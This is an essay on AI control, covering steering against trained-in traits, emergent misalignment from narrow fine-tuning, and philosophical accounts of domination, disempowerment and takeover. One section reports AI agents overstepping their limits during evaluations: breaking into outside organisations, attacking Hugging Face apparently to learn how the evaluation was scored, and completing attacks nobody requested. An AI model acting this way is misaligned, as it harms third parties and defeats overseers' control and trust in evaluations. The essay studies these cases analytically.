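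Researchers can also use steering while training a model on data that would teach it an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector for that trait during training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less in that direction. They then remove the vector, and running the finished model without it should preserve the model's other abilities.

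*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested preventative steering independently. Training on the unwanted data raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the models coherent but only partly suppressed what they had learned. Ordinary steering, applied to the original models as they answered, brought the traits below 6% and usually kept coherence above 89%. In the worst case, steering a Llama model against hallucination at a strength of 3 cut its coherence to 40%.

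These two results don't show which method is better, because the ordinary steering started from models that had never learned the unwanted traits, and each setting had only one run. The side effects on safety benchmarks were mostly improvements, except when steering against sycophancy in the Llama model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model far more widely than its developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

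*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests of steering on Llama 3.3 70B. Training on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers in the researchers' test from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The researchers then steered the trained model towards honesty with a vector taken from the original model. Two versions of this method reduced the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, training had lowered the score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%.

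The vector therefore made the model more honest than it was at the start but left about half of the misaligned answers, so its misalignment can't have been just a lack of honesty.

Even a very small change to the weights can be enough. The survey mentions a case with a single "rank-1" LoRA adapter, which trains two vectors, *a* and *b*, and adds their product to one of the model's weight matrices, *W*. For an input *x*, the output of that part of the model becomes

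W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

This has the same form as activation steering, with the vector *b* in place of *v* and the number *a*·*x* in place of *c*. The strength of the push varies with the input, but its direction is always the same. If that direction affects the model's behavior in general, training on finance can change its answers about medicine or politics.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this explanation. Narrow training shifted the models' internal states in moderately to highly similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions. But the effect was uneven, and the internal states a question produced before the training helped predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. The training seems to build on tendencies the model already has.

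They also looked for a different way to train the model that would teach the narrow task without the wider harm, but changing the learning schedule didn't produce a strong example. Other researchers have tried penalizing a model for departing from a reference model's output probabilities, which resembles the side-effect penalties for the robot and the vase. The difficulty is similar too, because the penalty has to allow the changes that the training is meant to produce.

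### Agents that go beyond their task

These experiments all measure how a model answers. Developers now also give models a goal and let them work towards it over many steps, using software and choosing their own means. This is goal delegation to an agent that, unlike Grace's horse, can hold the goal and plan how to reach it. The controller also needs the agent to stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions the controller has permitted. An agent can achieve its goal while exceeding that scope, like a courier who steals a car to deliver a parcel to London on time.

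In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

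These agents had lost none of the abilities that the steering benchmarks measure. They could plan, use tools and, in the OpenAI case, work together. This competence made the failures more serious, because a clumsy agent that strays outside its scope will often fail at whatever it tries there.

The causes may have differed. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, so its models may have had wrong information about which targets were permitted. OpenAI's agents seem to have treated the scoring system as worth investigating by unauthorised means. Clearer information would help with the first problem but might do little for the second, which concerns what the agent is willing to do.

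Greater ability can also make overstepping look more common. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports on simulations in which the UK's AI Security Institute had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these figures count completed attacks, they can't show whether Astra was more inclined to attack or simply better at finishing the attacks it began.

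OpenAI later shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires reliability, so by that definition OpenAI did not control whether the model stayed within scope, however often it did.

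Reliability of this kind is hard to establish by testing. Suppose an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000. In a trial of 100 tasks, it has about a 90% chance of never overstepping, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. A company that then gave it 100,000 tasks a day could expect it to overstep about 100 times a day. A corrigible agent would stop whenever somebody told it to, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

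## Whether control is a fixed quantity and what total takeover would mean

An AI model that learns to use new tools can do more damage outside its authorised scope, but its operators can also ask it to do more. Grace describes a similar gain with a horse. Suppose the horse tries to support your commands whenever it has a choice. You then have all the control that anyone has over it, but neither of you can deliberately set its heart rate or get it to ride a bicycle. If it learns these skills, you gain control over more of what it does, and nobody loses any control. Grace concludes that taking something over is not zero-sum.

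The example assumes that you can direct how the horse uses its new skills. A horse that learns to open its stable door has also gained a skill, but you now have less control over where it spends the night.

tsvibt likewise argues that control is not conserved. If two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both cause it to break. If we ask whether each throw was enough to break the window, both throwers get full credit. If we ask whether the window would have survived without that throw, neither gets any. In neither case do the shares add up to 100%. tsvibt adds that different kinds of control may not be interchangeable. An agent's goal determines the direction of its effect on the world, while its decision-making determines the size of the effect. Asking what fraction of the ride to London belongs to the rider is therefore a little like asking what fraction of a rectangle's area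 comes from its length.

But the rock throwers want the same result. Two people who want the same room at different temperatures can't both succeed. Control can grow when there are more things to adjust or when people want compatible results, but controllers who want to set the same thing to different values still compete.

### Influence at different ranks

Managers often assume that if workers gain influence, supervisors must lose it. Tannenbaum (1962), in *Control in Organizations*, reviewed studies that tested this assumption. He defined control as any process in which a person or group intentionally affects what another will do. Researchers typically measured it by asking members of an organisation to rate, on a five-point scale, how much say or influence each rank had. They took higher ratings across the ranks to mean more total control, and compared this total with how well the organisation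 performed.

| Organisations | Measure of performance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 departments of an industrial service company | Productivity records | Workers, supervisors and managers all had more influence in the top third than in the bottom third |
| 4 local unions | Effectiveness and activity | The two more effective unions had the highest totals |
| 40 insurance agencies | Sales volume | All three ranks of agents had more influence in the 20 agencies with high sales |
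| Over 100 local Leagues of Women Voters | Ratings by the national office | Members of effective leagues had more influence, and leaders had no less |
| 30 car dealerships | Sales growth and other criteria | No relationship with total control |

In a comparison of two power plants, workers rated their own influence at 2.64 in the older plant and 3.12 in the newly automated one. The rating for foremen was also higher in the new plant, at 3.51 compared with 2.42, while the front office's was about the same, at 4.56 in the old plant and 4.48 in the new one. In the old plant, 36% of workers were very satisfied with their immediate supervisor, compared with 66% in the new one, so they don't seem to have resented the foremen's greater influence. But the plants also differed in their technology and in the skills the jobs required, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of influence.

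An experiment in a large clerical organisation comes closer to testing cause and effect. About 200 clerks gained authority over matters such as work assignments, holidays and overtime. They reported more control for themselves and no corresponding loss for their supervisors, and their productivity rose. Productivity also rose in another group whose control the company had reduced, but morale and loyalty fell there, and Tannenbaum doubted that the arrangement could last. The result still suggests that an organisation can raise output for a while without raising total control.

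Giving everyone more influence can also leave them less free. Members of the effective unions influenced their leaders and one another, and they behaved more uniformly than members of the ineffective ones. Tannenbaum concluded that people who exercise more control in such organisations are not controlled any less. Grace's rider, by contrast, loses no freedom when the horse learns a new skill.

### Perceived influence and power

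These studies measure perceived influence, which is not the same as power. The ratings have no fixed unit, so "a great deal" of influence in one department may amount to less than "some" in another. Success may also raise the ratings, rather than result from greater influence, if people credit everyone with influence when their department is doing well. The clerical experiment avoids part of this problem because the clerks' actual authority changed first. In the power plants, supervisors largely agreed with the workers' ratings, though both groups could have shared the same impression.

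Ratings also don't show who would win a conflict. Workers and managers may both have a lot of influence over how a department does its work. If the managers want to close it and the workers want to keep it open, one side will lose, and the questionnaire doesn't show which. Tannenbaum's results are good evidence that several ranks can feel influential at once, but weaker evidence that power itself has grown.

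Later results were mixed. *Task-Relevant Control in Organizations* (1979) surveyed 526 people at four levels in 20 regional offices of an insurance company. It asked about both general influence and control over specific responsibilities, and compared the answers with an independent measure of effectiveness. The predicted relationships only partly held, and the general manager's control mattered more than expected. In Yugoslavia, B. Kavčič found no correlation between the amount of power in a firm and its efficiency, and Veljko Rus reported the reverse of Tannenbaum's result.

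A meta-analysis of 120 samples, which Rijsdijk co-wrote, found that controlling results, controlling behaviour and relying on shared norms all generally improved performance and complemented one another. This gives some support to the claim that a manager who uses one of these methods need not give up another. But the finding concerns ways of exercising control, and doesn't show that several ranks can gain power together.

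### All the control that anyone has

Grace finds no clear notion of "all the control" if the amount of control can change, because there will always be things that you can't adjust. For example, you can't currently adjust the shape of a horse's mitochondria. Some changes are impossible because nobody has the means to make them, and others because the horse couldn't support them.

One reader of the essay rejected the alternative view that taking over the world means having the causal power to change everything. By that standard, everybody has already taken over the world. Small causes can have large effects, so anything you do will change the lives of all future people, but in ways you can't foresee.

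Grace prefers to speak of all the control that anyone has. This is clearer, but you still have to decide who counts as "anyone". She asks whether a virus you can't stop from spreading has some of the universe's control. If control requires a feedback loop, as the commenter on tsvibt's essay proposed, the virus probably has none, because it doesn't vary its actions to keep the number of infections at a target. In that case, a ruler could have all the control that anyone has and still die of the virus.

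Even this may not amount to a takeover, because new ways to exert control keep appearing. If they automatically go to whoever already had control, Grace is willing to call it a takeover. But the horse might learn to ride a bicycle and keep that power for itself, or somebody might create a new agent with its own powers, and the controller's share of control would then shrink. If our world works like this, she is inclined to say nobody can take it over. Even a nearly omniscient controller would face this obstacle unless it could use its knowledge to secure the new powers.

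### A share of a growing total

A simple model illustrates how much depends on who receives the new control. It is not a measurement, since control has no agreed unit. Suppose that the total starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is e^(gt). An incumbent who starts with all of it keeps the original 1 and receives a fraction *p* of everything new. The incumbent's share is then

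s(t) = [1 + p(e^(gt) − 1)]/e^(gt) = p + (1 − p)e^(−gt)

The table uses a growth rate of 10% a year. The last column gives the incumbent's amount of control after ten years, from a starting amount of 100.

| Fraction of new control received, p | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years | Share in the long run | Amount after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 272 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 90% | 90% | 255 |
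| 0.5 | 68% | 52% | 50% | 186 |
| 0 | 37% | 5% | 0% | 100 |

With p = 0.5, the incumbent's share of control falls from 100% to about 68% in ten years and tends to 50%. Over the same ten years, the amount of control it has nearly doubles, so it can do everything it could before and much more, but it no longer has all the control. The growth rate affects only how quickly the share falls. At 20% a year, the share would reach 68% in five years and would still tend to 50%.

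If the party starts with a share s₀ instead of everything, the formula becomes

s(t) = p + (s₀ − p)e^(−gt)

A newcomer that starts with 10% and receives half of what is new therefore has about 35% after ten years, without taking anything from anyone. In the long run, it will hold as much as everyone else combined.

The fraction *p* need not stay constant. If people receive new control in proportion to what they already have, somebody who has everything keeps everything. But if newcomers receive 2% of the new control and existing holders divide the rest in proportion to their shares, then at 10% annual growth the incumbent's share is e^(−0.002t), which halves about every 350 years. The share approaches zero, so this doesn't seem to be a takeover by Grace's test. But most people would say that someone who held over half of the world's control for three centuries had taken over the world. It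 might be more useful to ask how long a takeover would last than whether it would be permanent.

All control also counts equally in the model, but authority over who may breed horses, or who may build new AI models, matters more than most other powers because it can change *p*. An incumbent with this authority could let others have many of the new powers and still limit what they received later. The model's assumption that old control keeps its value can also fail. Someone with a monopoly on horses would have lost much of their influence over transport when cars arrived, even if they had kept every horse.

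### Influencing agents through other agents

A controller that doesn't receive a new power may still be able to influence the agent that does. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) studies how a designer can use the agents it controls to influence those it doesn't. In one example, every robot in a warehouse is supposed to return the tools it uses, but another company brings in a robot that saves time by not returning them. The designer can't reprogram this robot, but can program some of the others to punish it.

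The incentives can resemble a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. Each pair of numbers in the table gives robot A's payoff and then robot B's.

| | B follows the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the rule | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| A breaks the rule | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

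A rule-breaker gets 10 instead of 2 when it meets an ordinary rule-follower, a gain of 8. A punishing robot responds to rule-breaking by breaking the rule itself, which leaves the offender with at most −5, a loss of 7. If robots meet at random, and rule-breakers gain nothing on average from meeting one another, punishers must make up over 53% of all punishers and ordinary rule-followers to make breaking the rule unprofitable. If the offender lost 22 instead of 7, about 27% would be enough.

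If the threat of punishment works, nobody breaks the rule and the designer never has to carry out the threat. The designer's influence then comes from power held in reserve. But the other robots must know about the punishment and respond rationally to it, and the punishers must be able to detect offences. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that rule-breakers act alone. A coordinated group might be harder to deter.

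They also tested influence over an agent that learns by trial and error. A "teacher" controlled by the designer repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with a "student" the designer did not control. The student got 10 if both cooperated, −6 if both defected, 13 if it alone defected, and −13 if it alone cooperated. The teacher aimed to get the student to cooperate, regardless of its own payoff.

One teaching strategy was tit-for-tat, in which the teacher copies the student's previous move. Suppose the student is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains it 3 points if the teacher cooperates and 7 if the teacher defects, or 5 on average. But the teacher will defect in the next round, which lowers the student's payoff in that round by an average of 21 points. A student that gives the next round 90% of the weight of the present one compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 18.9, so it should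 learn to cooperate. A student that considers only the immediate payoff has no reason to cooperate.

The experiments broadly matched this reasoning. Tit-for-tat gave disappointing results with students that learned only from immediate payoffs. Students that took later payoffs into account cooperated almost 100% of the time if they experimented enough with both moves. When they rarely experimented, tit-for-tat was a worse teacher than another learner.

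Brafman and Tennenholtz could also calculate a nearly optimal strategy for teaching the simpler student, by keeping track of how it valued each move. When the student was predictable, this strategy got it to cooperate nearly all the time. The calculation covered about 40,000 possible states of the student and took 12 hours on a 1990s workstation. The more forward-looking student had about 10¹⁸ states, far too many for this calculation. The teacher therefore lacked computing capacity, as Grace's rider did, but a simple rule worked well because the student worked out much of what to do itself.

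How much a teacher can achieve also depends on the student and the game. If every payoff from one move is higher than every payoff from the other, a student that learns from payoffs will choose the higher-payoff move whatever the teacher does. In other games, the best possible teaching strategy sets an upper limit on anyone's influence over that student. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat this limit as a property of the student's learning method.

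Tit-for-tat also gives the student influence over the teacher, because each of the teacher's moves depends on the student's last one. Once the student cooperates, both players can reliably get 10 instead of −6. Neither player had to lose control over its payoff for the other to gain some, although a designer who relied on threats alone might not give the other side comparable influence.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

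Control can also shrink without passing to anyone else. When a horse bolts in a panic, its rider can no longer steer, and the horse may not be steering either. In the least effective of Tannenbaum's unions, both members and leaders had little influence, and one long-standing member complained that grievances got lost. But a union representative thought the company could make the workers' lives hard if it wanted to, so some of the lost control may have passed to the company. Whether control has shrunk or passed to someone else therefore depends on whose control we count.

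Chin and colleagues argue that AI could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. If being in control means reliably achieving the goals you set, disruption alone can make you lose it. People might be unable to agree on a goal, receive distorted or outdated information, or act at the wrong time. None of this requires a superintelligent AI, and Chin and colleagues hold that such losses have long been possible.

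Suppose job applicants use AI models to write thousands of applications and employers use other models to reject most of them. Employers may then find it harder to identify good candidates, and good candidates may find it harder to get interviews. Both groups would have lost some control over hiring, but neither set of models would have gained goals of its own or any say over who gets the jobs beyond its assigned task.

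Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as Chin and colleagues summarise their work, describe how this process could happen gradually to civilisation as a whole. Incentives could lead the economy, culture and states, each in its own way, to drift away from what people want, until people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes to any meaningful extent. Their argument covers both relative and absolute disempowerment. The share model illustrates only relative loss, because the incumbent's amount of control never falls. Absolute loss would also require powers that people already have to stop working. Strikes, for example, would lose much of their force if employers no longer needed the workers. The employers would then gain some of the power the workers lost, even if no AI gained any.

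One reply, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that people never had control and so cannot lose it. This is somewhat plausible if control means humanity as a whole steering its economy or culture, but much less convincing for narrower goals. A town that reliably supplies its residents with clean water has control that it could lose, whether or not anybody controls the course of history. Chin and colleagues allow for this difference by treating control as relative to a particular person or group and level of goal.

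Their definition is broad enough to include fairly trivial losses, such as a power cut that ruins dinner. Stix and colleagues (2025) propose judging loss of control by its severity and persistence, which would distinguish the power cut from a lasting failure of the food supply. A loss of control could persist even if nobody gained from it and everyone involved wanted it to end. For example, an employer who switched off its filter while applicants went on using AI would have to read thousands of applications, and an applicant who wrote a single application by hand might never be noticed.

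## When useful influence is also domination

When automated hiring leaves both employers and applicants worse off, they lose control even if nobody gains it. Political philosophers have paid more attention to a different situation, in which one party has power over another but doesn't use it. According to Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, one of Philip Pettit's examples of unfreedom is a horse that has been "given its head". The horse picks the path and the pace, but the rider still holds the reins. Shand (2014), in *Just Freedom*, a review of Pettit's book of the same name, concludes that such freedom is accidental because it depends on somebody else's favour.

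Pettit calls the horse's situation domination, from the Latin *dominatio*, which described a slave's dependence on a master's will. A kind master might let a slave do almost anything, but the Romans still considered the slave unfree. If Pettit is right, a controller can dominate an agent even while interfering very little and leaving its normal functioning intact.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts with a choice between options, such as speaking for the government, speaking against it or staying silent. Someone interferes with the choice if they remove an option, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Lying about someone's options is therefore interference. It is like putting an ice pack on a thermostat's sensor, which changes what the heater does without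 touching the dial.

A person dominates someone else's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics. The employer lets the employee speak freely at election time, but could withdraw that permission. Pettit calls such a power "arbitrary", meaning unchecked, which doesn't imply that anyone has used it badly.

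*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares three theories of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought a choice was unfree only if something prevented a person from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that prisoners could then free themselves by learning to like prison. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors that nobody wants to use. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will, and argues that the doorkeeper is ultimately in charge even if every door stays open.

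| Situation | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner has come to like prison | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Every door is open, but a doorkeeper could shut them | Free | Free | Unfree |
| A rockfall blocks the road a traveller wants to take | Unfree | Not unfree | Unable to choose the road, so the question of freedom doesn't arise |

The doorkeeper has the reserve power described in earlier sections. Pettit calls it "standby" control, as opposed to the active control of someone who shuts a door.

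Pettit's favourite human case is Nora, in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021), an imagined conversation based on Pettit's books, describes how her husband Torvald dotes on her and denies her almost nothing. He forbids macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. But nineteenth-century law gives him great power over what she may do, so her freedom would end if he turned against her.

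Someone can also interfere without dominating. In an example from Simpson, you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask them to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend makes you wait, they restrict your choice on terms you set and can change. If they instead kept the key out of concern for your health, they would be dominating you, however good their intentions. As Simpson reads Pettit, preventing domination requires an external check on the powerful person, because they could abandon their own moral principles.

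### Whose power counts

In the 2026 paper, Pettit allows that dominating any choice may be bad to some extent, but considers it clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as communicating, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They don't need protection against trivial penalties, and social norms can sometimes protect them as well as a law would.

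He also assumes that domination matters only when its victims are individual human beings or groups of them. The rider's power over the horse illustrates domination, but by this standard the horse isn't a victim, because it isn't a person with basic liberties.

A person can be dominated without knowing it, but the dominator has to know about their power to interfere. Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict a tenant at any time for any reason, but neither of them has read that clause. On Pettit's account, the landlord gains the power to interfere when they read it, and from then on dominates the tenant, even if the tenant never finds out.

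This requirement helps Pettit answer Simpson's main objection. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, none strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson argues that if one kind master dominates a slave, then three who could join forces must also dominate theirs. But everyone in society is exposed to others who could join forces against them, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

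Pettit replies that you are dominated if an existing agent can interfere with you, but not if such an agent could merely come into existence. He gives the example of someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would back them up in an attack. If they don't know this, they don't yet dominate the newcomer, though there is a danger that they will.

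The reply avoids the conclusion that domination is everywhere, but it has a drawback. Simpson describes an Indian village where upper-caste people would once have attacked a Dalit (a member of the castes formerly called "untouchable") for using the communal well. Suppose all the villagers now reject caste. None of them would expect support for an attack, so by Pettit's test they don't dominate the Dalit. But his safety now depends on their convictions, and Pettit doesn't accept a single master's convictions as a safeguard. Pettit could answer that the villagers aren't a master, only people who might combine to become one. That difference is real, but it may not reassure the Dalit.

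### Being ranked as inferior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks Pettit misidentifies what is wrong with slavery and caste. In a 2023 book that Pettit's paper examines, Kolodny argues that people have a claim against subordination, by which he means being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. One person may rank below another because the other has power over them, has more power over third parties, or receives more respect for no good reason.

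A difference in power is not enough by itself. It must also affect how the people treat or regard each other. The stronger person may exercise the power or welcome having it, or the weaker one may submit to it, which includes fearing it and being grateful when the other doesn't use it. Kolodny also holds that "tempering" factors can make an inequality harmless or less harmful. For example, it may be brief, limited to one setting, easy to escape, or part of a relationship that is more deeply equal.

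The two accounts often agree, as they do about a slave, who suffers both wrongs, but either wrong can occur without the other. A mugger can dominate a judge for a minute without ranking above the judge in any social hierarchy. Someone whose neighbours snub them may rank below those neighbours even if none of the neighbours has any power to interfere in that person's life.

Pettit replies that people in servitude complain mainly of being at the master's mercy, and only secondarily of their rank. He adds that Kolodny's account makes the wrong too easy to cure without changing the law. On that account, Pettit argues, Nora's subordination disappears if Torvald is entirely well disposed and doesn't welcome his power, even though he could still ruin her. She could also end it herself by being indifferent or defiant, which implies that people who submit are partly to blame. Pettit says legal protection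 from domination works differently, like antibodies, which make someone immune whether or not the person knows about them.

The point about Torvald seems hasty. By Pettit's own summary, any one of the three reactions is enough for subordination, and gratitude for unused power counts as submission. Torvald therefore can't end Nora's subordination through restraint as long as she is grateful for that restraint. The objection about blame is stronger, because it is hard to see why someone who reasonably fears a powerful person should be at fault for showing that fear.

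### Keeping an agent weaker

tsvibt defines domination for a different purpose, which is to describe how one part of a mind, or one agent, controls another. The definition makes no moral judgement and doesn't require the elements to be people. One element is superior to another if, among other things, its control is more forceful, covers more areas and is more creative in finding new ways to act. It dominates the other if it acts to make or keep itself superior. It might do this by cutting off the other's access to some areas, by punishing it or threatening to punish it for gaining control, or by weakening it.

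If a horse learns to open its stable door, its owner might move the bolt out of reach, punish the horse for trying the door, or feed it so little that it has no energy to wander.

The essay gives a practical reason for domination. A delegate that isn't pursuing other things is more predictable, more reliable and less of a threat, so a superior can more easily set the criteria by which it acts. Domination works best on agents without much ambition, because an agent with far-reaching goals will probably find that escaping domination helps with most of them, and so has more reason to resist. Asking a free person to do something doesn't fit this pattern, because the person can refuse and the asker is not their superior.

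Domination can also make a delegate less useful. Moving the bolt has almost no downside for the owner, but half-starving the horse makes it slow on the road as well as in the stable. Grace points out that a horse's new skills could give its rider more control, so a rider who keeps the horse from learning them also misses that extra control.

Pettit's definition concerns what someone is able to do, while tsvibt's concerns what someone does. If Torvald only holds his legal position, he dominates Nora in Pettit's sense but perhaps not in tsvibt's. If he also stops her from learning a trade to keep her dependent on him, he dominates her in both senses. A prison warden who searches cells for weapons keeps the prisoners weaker than the guards. But if courts strictly limit the warden's power and prisoners can appeal to them, that power is not unchecked, so the searches need not be domination in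 Pettit's sense.

### Four cases

The table gives each account's verdict on four cases: a horse, an employee, a corrigible AI (one that accepts correction and shutdown) and people who depend on a powerful AI. None of the three philosophers discusses this set of cases, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Pettit: unchecked power to interfere | Kolodny: inferior rank | tsvibt: keeping another weaker |
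|---|---|---|---|
| A ridden horse | No, because a horse isn't a person | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the rider holds back its abilities |
| An employee | Yes, if the employer can punish them at will for using a basic liberty | Yes, if their managers rank above them and nothing tempers it | Yes, if the employer keeps them from gaining skills or influence |
| A corrigible AI | Only if the AI counts as a person | No, because it isn't a natural person | Only if its operators also keep it weak |
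| People who depend on a powerful AI | Yes, if the AI can interfere at will and knows it | Not by the AI, but perhaps by the people who run it | Only if the AI acts to keep them weaker |

If we extended Pettit's account to animals, a horse in self-carriage, which keeps its pace without repeated cues, would be under the same reserve power as one whose rider cues it at every stride. Good riding would make the horse more comfortable but no freer. Laws against cruelty would do more for its freedom, because they limit what even a bad rider may do.

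The accounts disagree most clearly about the employee when no individual is in charge. One example is a firm whose board votes on every dismissal and can dismiss anyone for any reason. Pettit thinks that a collective can have a will of its own and dominate people. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective, so he would have to look for individuals who stand above the employee, such as the board's members. On either account, an employee who could easily find an equally good job has less to complain of, because the job's hierarchy is easy to escape and the threat of dismissal gives the firm little power over them.

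A corrigible AI can be willing to be controlled without being free. If it were a person, its willingness would not satisfy Pettit, because it would resemble the prisoner who has come to like prison. Its designers would also have created its preference for being controlled. On tsvibt's account, however, corrigibility reduces the need for domination. Operators keep an agent weak so that it can't escape their control, but an agent that wouldn't try to escape could safely become stronger. Operators who can't tell whether an agent is corrigible will probably restrict its access anyway.

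People who depend on an AI could be dominated even if it treated them well. Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably brings about a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances, and an AI model could meet this definition. If such a system managed a town's medicines and could withhold them at will, the residents would be in Nora's position. The system wouldn't dominate them if it didn't know that it could use its position against anyone, but a company that controlled the system and knew it had this power might.

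Queloz raised a similar worry about AI systems that advise people on how to live, warning that others could use them to manipulate users under conditions of unequal power. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. But on Pettit's account, users whose protection depends on a developer's continued good behaviour still live by the developer's permission, so they would also need a check that the developer couldn't remove.

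### Losing power without a master

Domination is only one of the ways in which people might lose power to AI. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- **Domination**: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- **Incapacitation**: AI systems undermine people's ability to build good lives, for example by making it harder to get food, shelter or company.
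- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The word "illegitimate" excludes cases like the honourable basketball coach, an example Bales takes from Amy Allen. The coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for the good of their careers, so the coach doesn't disempower them. Pettit would want to know whether the players could remove the coach. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power legitimate, but suggests it may depend on whether the powerful party could ignore the interests of those under its power.

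Each loss can happen without the others. An AI that took over farmland for its own purposes might leave people hungry without giving them an order. A more benevolent one might provide excellent food, housing and medicine and leave everyone alone in their daily lives, while making all the decisions about civilisation's future. People would then be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. They would also be dominated in Pettit's sense if the AI could withdraw these benefits at will.

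Bales distinguishes potential domination, in which AI systems could control people, from active domination, in which they do. He considers potential domination plausible if capable AI systems come to run the military and the economy and use this to gain further power. Even then it isn't certain, because AI systems that cared about people might set up institutions to restrain the others. He therefore focuses on active domination, which is harder to predict. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

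People might also lose influence gradually without any AI trying to take it, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. Voting and consumer choice would become less effective as AI replaced human labour and thought. Pettit's account doesn't easily cover this, because domination requires an agent with the power to interfere. If nobody had that power, citizens would be more like the traveller who finds the road blocked by a rockfall. Pettit could still blame the state for failing to help. He thinks a state should support people whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly because others could otherwise exploit their need.

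### Controlling something that resembles a person

In the cases of human disempowerment, people have too little control over AI. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks whether they could also have too much, although discussions of AI usually assume that more control is better. Controlling another person completely is wrong, and Nyholm argues that wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person may be wrong too, at least symbolically.

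He breaks control down into several dimensions. A controller may have more or less of each:

- The thing acts in line with the controller's values, wishes or instructions.
- The controller understands it.
- The controller can monitor it.
- The controller can intervene, and do so precisely and often.
- The controller can change it or stop it.

A person who had all of these in full, in a wide range of circumstances, would have maximum control. In practice, different people often hold different parts of that control. For example, a user might give an AI its instructions, while only the developer can change or stop the AI.

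Nyholm's example is the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021. Musk said that it would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. It had no face and no clear personality, which Nyholm thinks makes it easy to treat as a tool. Treating a robot that closely resembled a woman this way would be more troubling, even if it had no inner life, because of what the relationship would represent.

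Giving up control of a person-like AI may be unsafe, but keeping control of it may be wrong. One way to avoid this dilemma is to make AI systems resemble people only when there is a strong reason to. Another is to design AI so that controlling it is a form of self-control, which many philosophers consider a virtue. For example, an AI that helped someone keep to their own plans might count as an extension of that person.

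Vacek (2023) replies that people should want limited but considerable control over AI, a position that Chin and colleagues compare with Nyholm's. Vacek argues in part that no sensible person wants complete control. A jealous partner may want to decide whom someone meets, but not how often they blink or how much cereal they eat, because controlling all of that would take up all their time. Complete control of an AI would likewise defeat the purpose of having a system that can work by itself. Grace's rider has much the same reason for not wanting to control the horse's muscles.

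Vacek also denies that considerable control over another person is always wrong. Parents, teachers and employers often have such control, and their roles require them to use it but also limit it. An employer may check that people do their work properly, but may not interfere with their religion. Control of a robot might be acceptable on similar terms, if it stays within the purpose the robot was made for.

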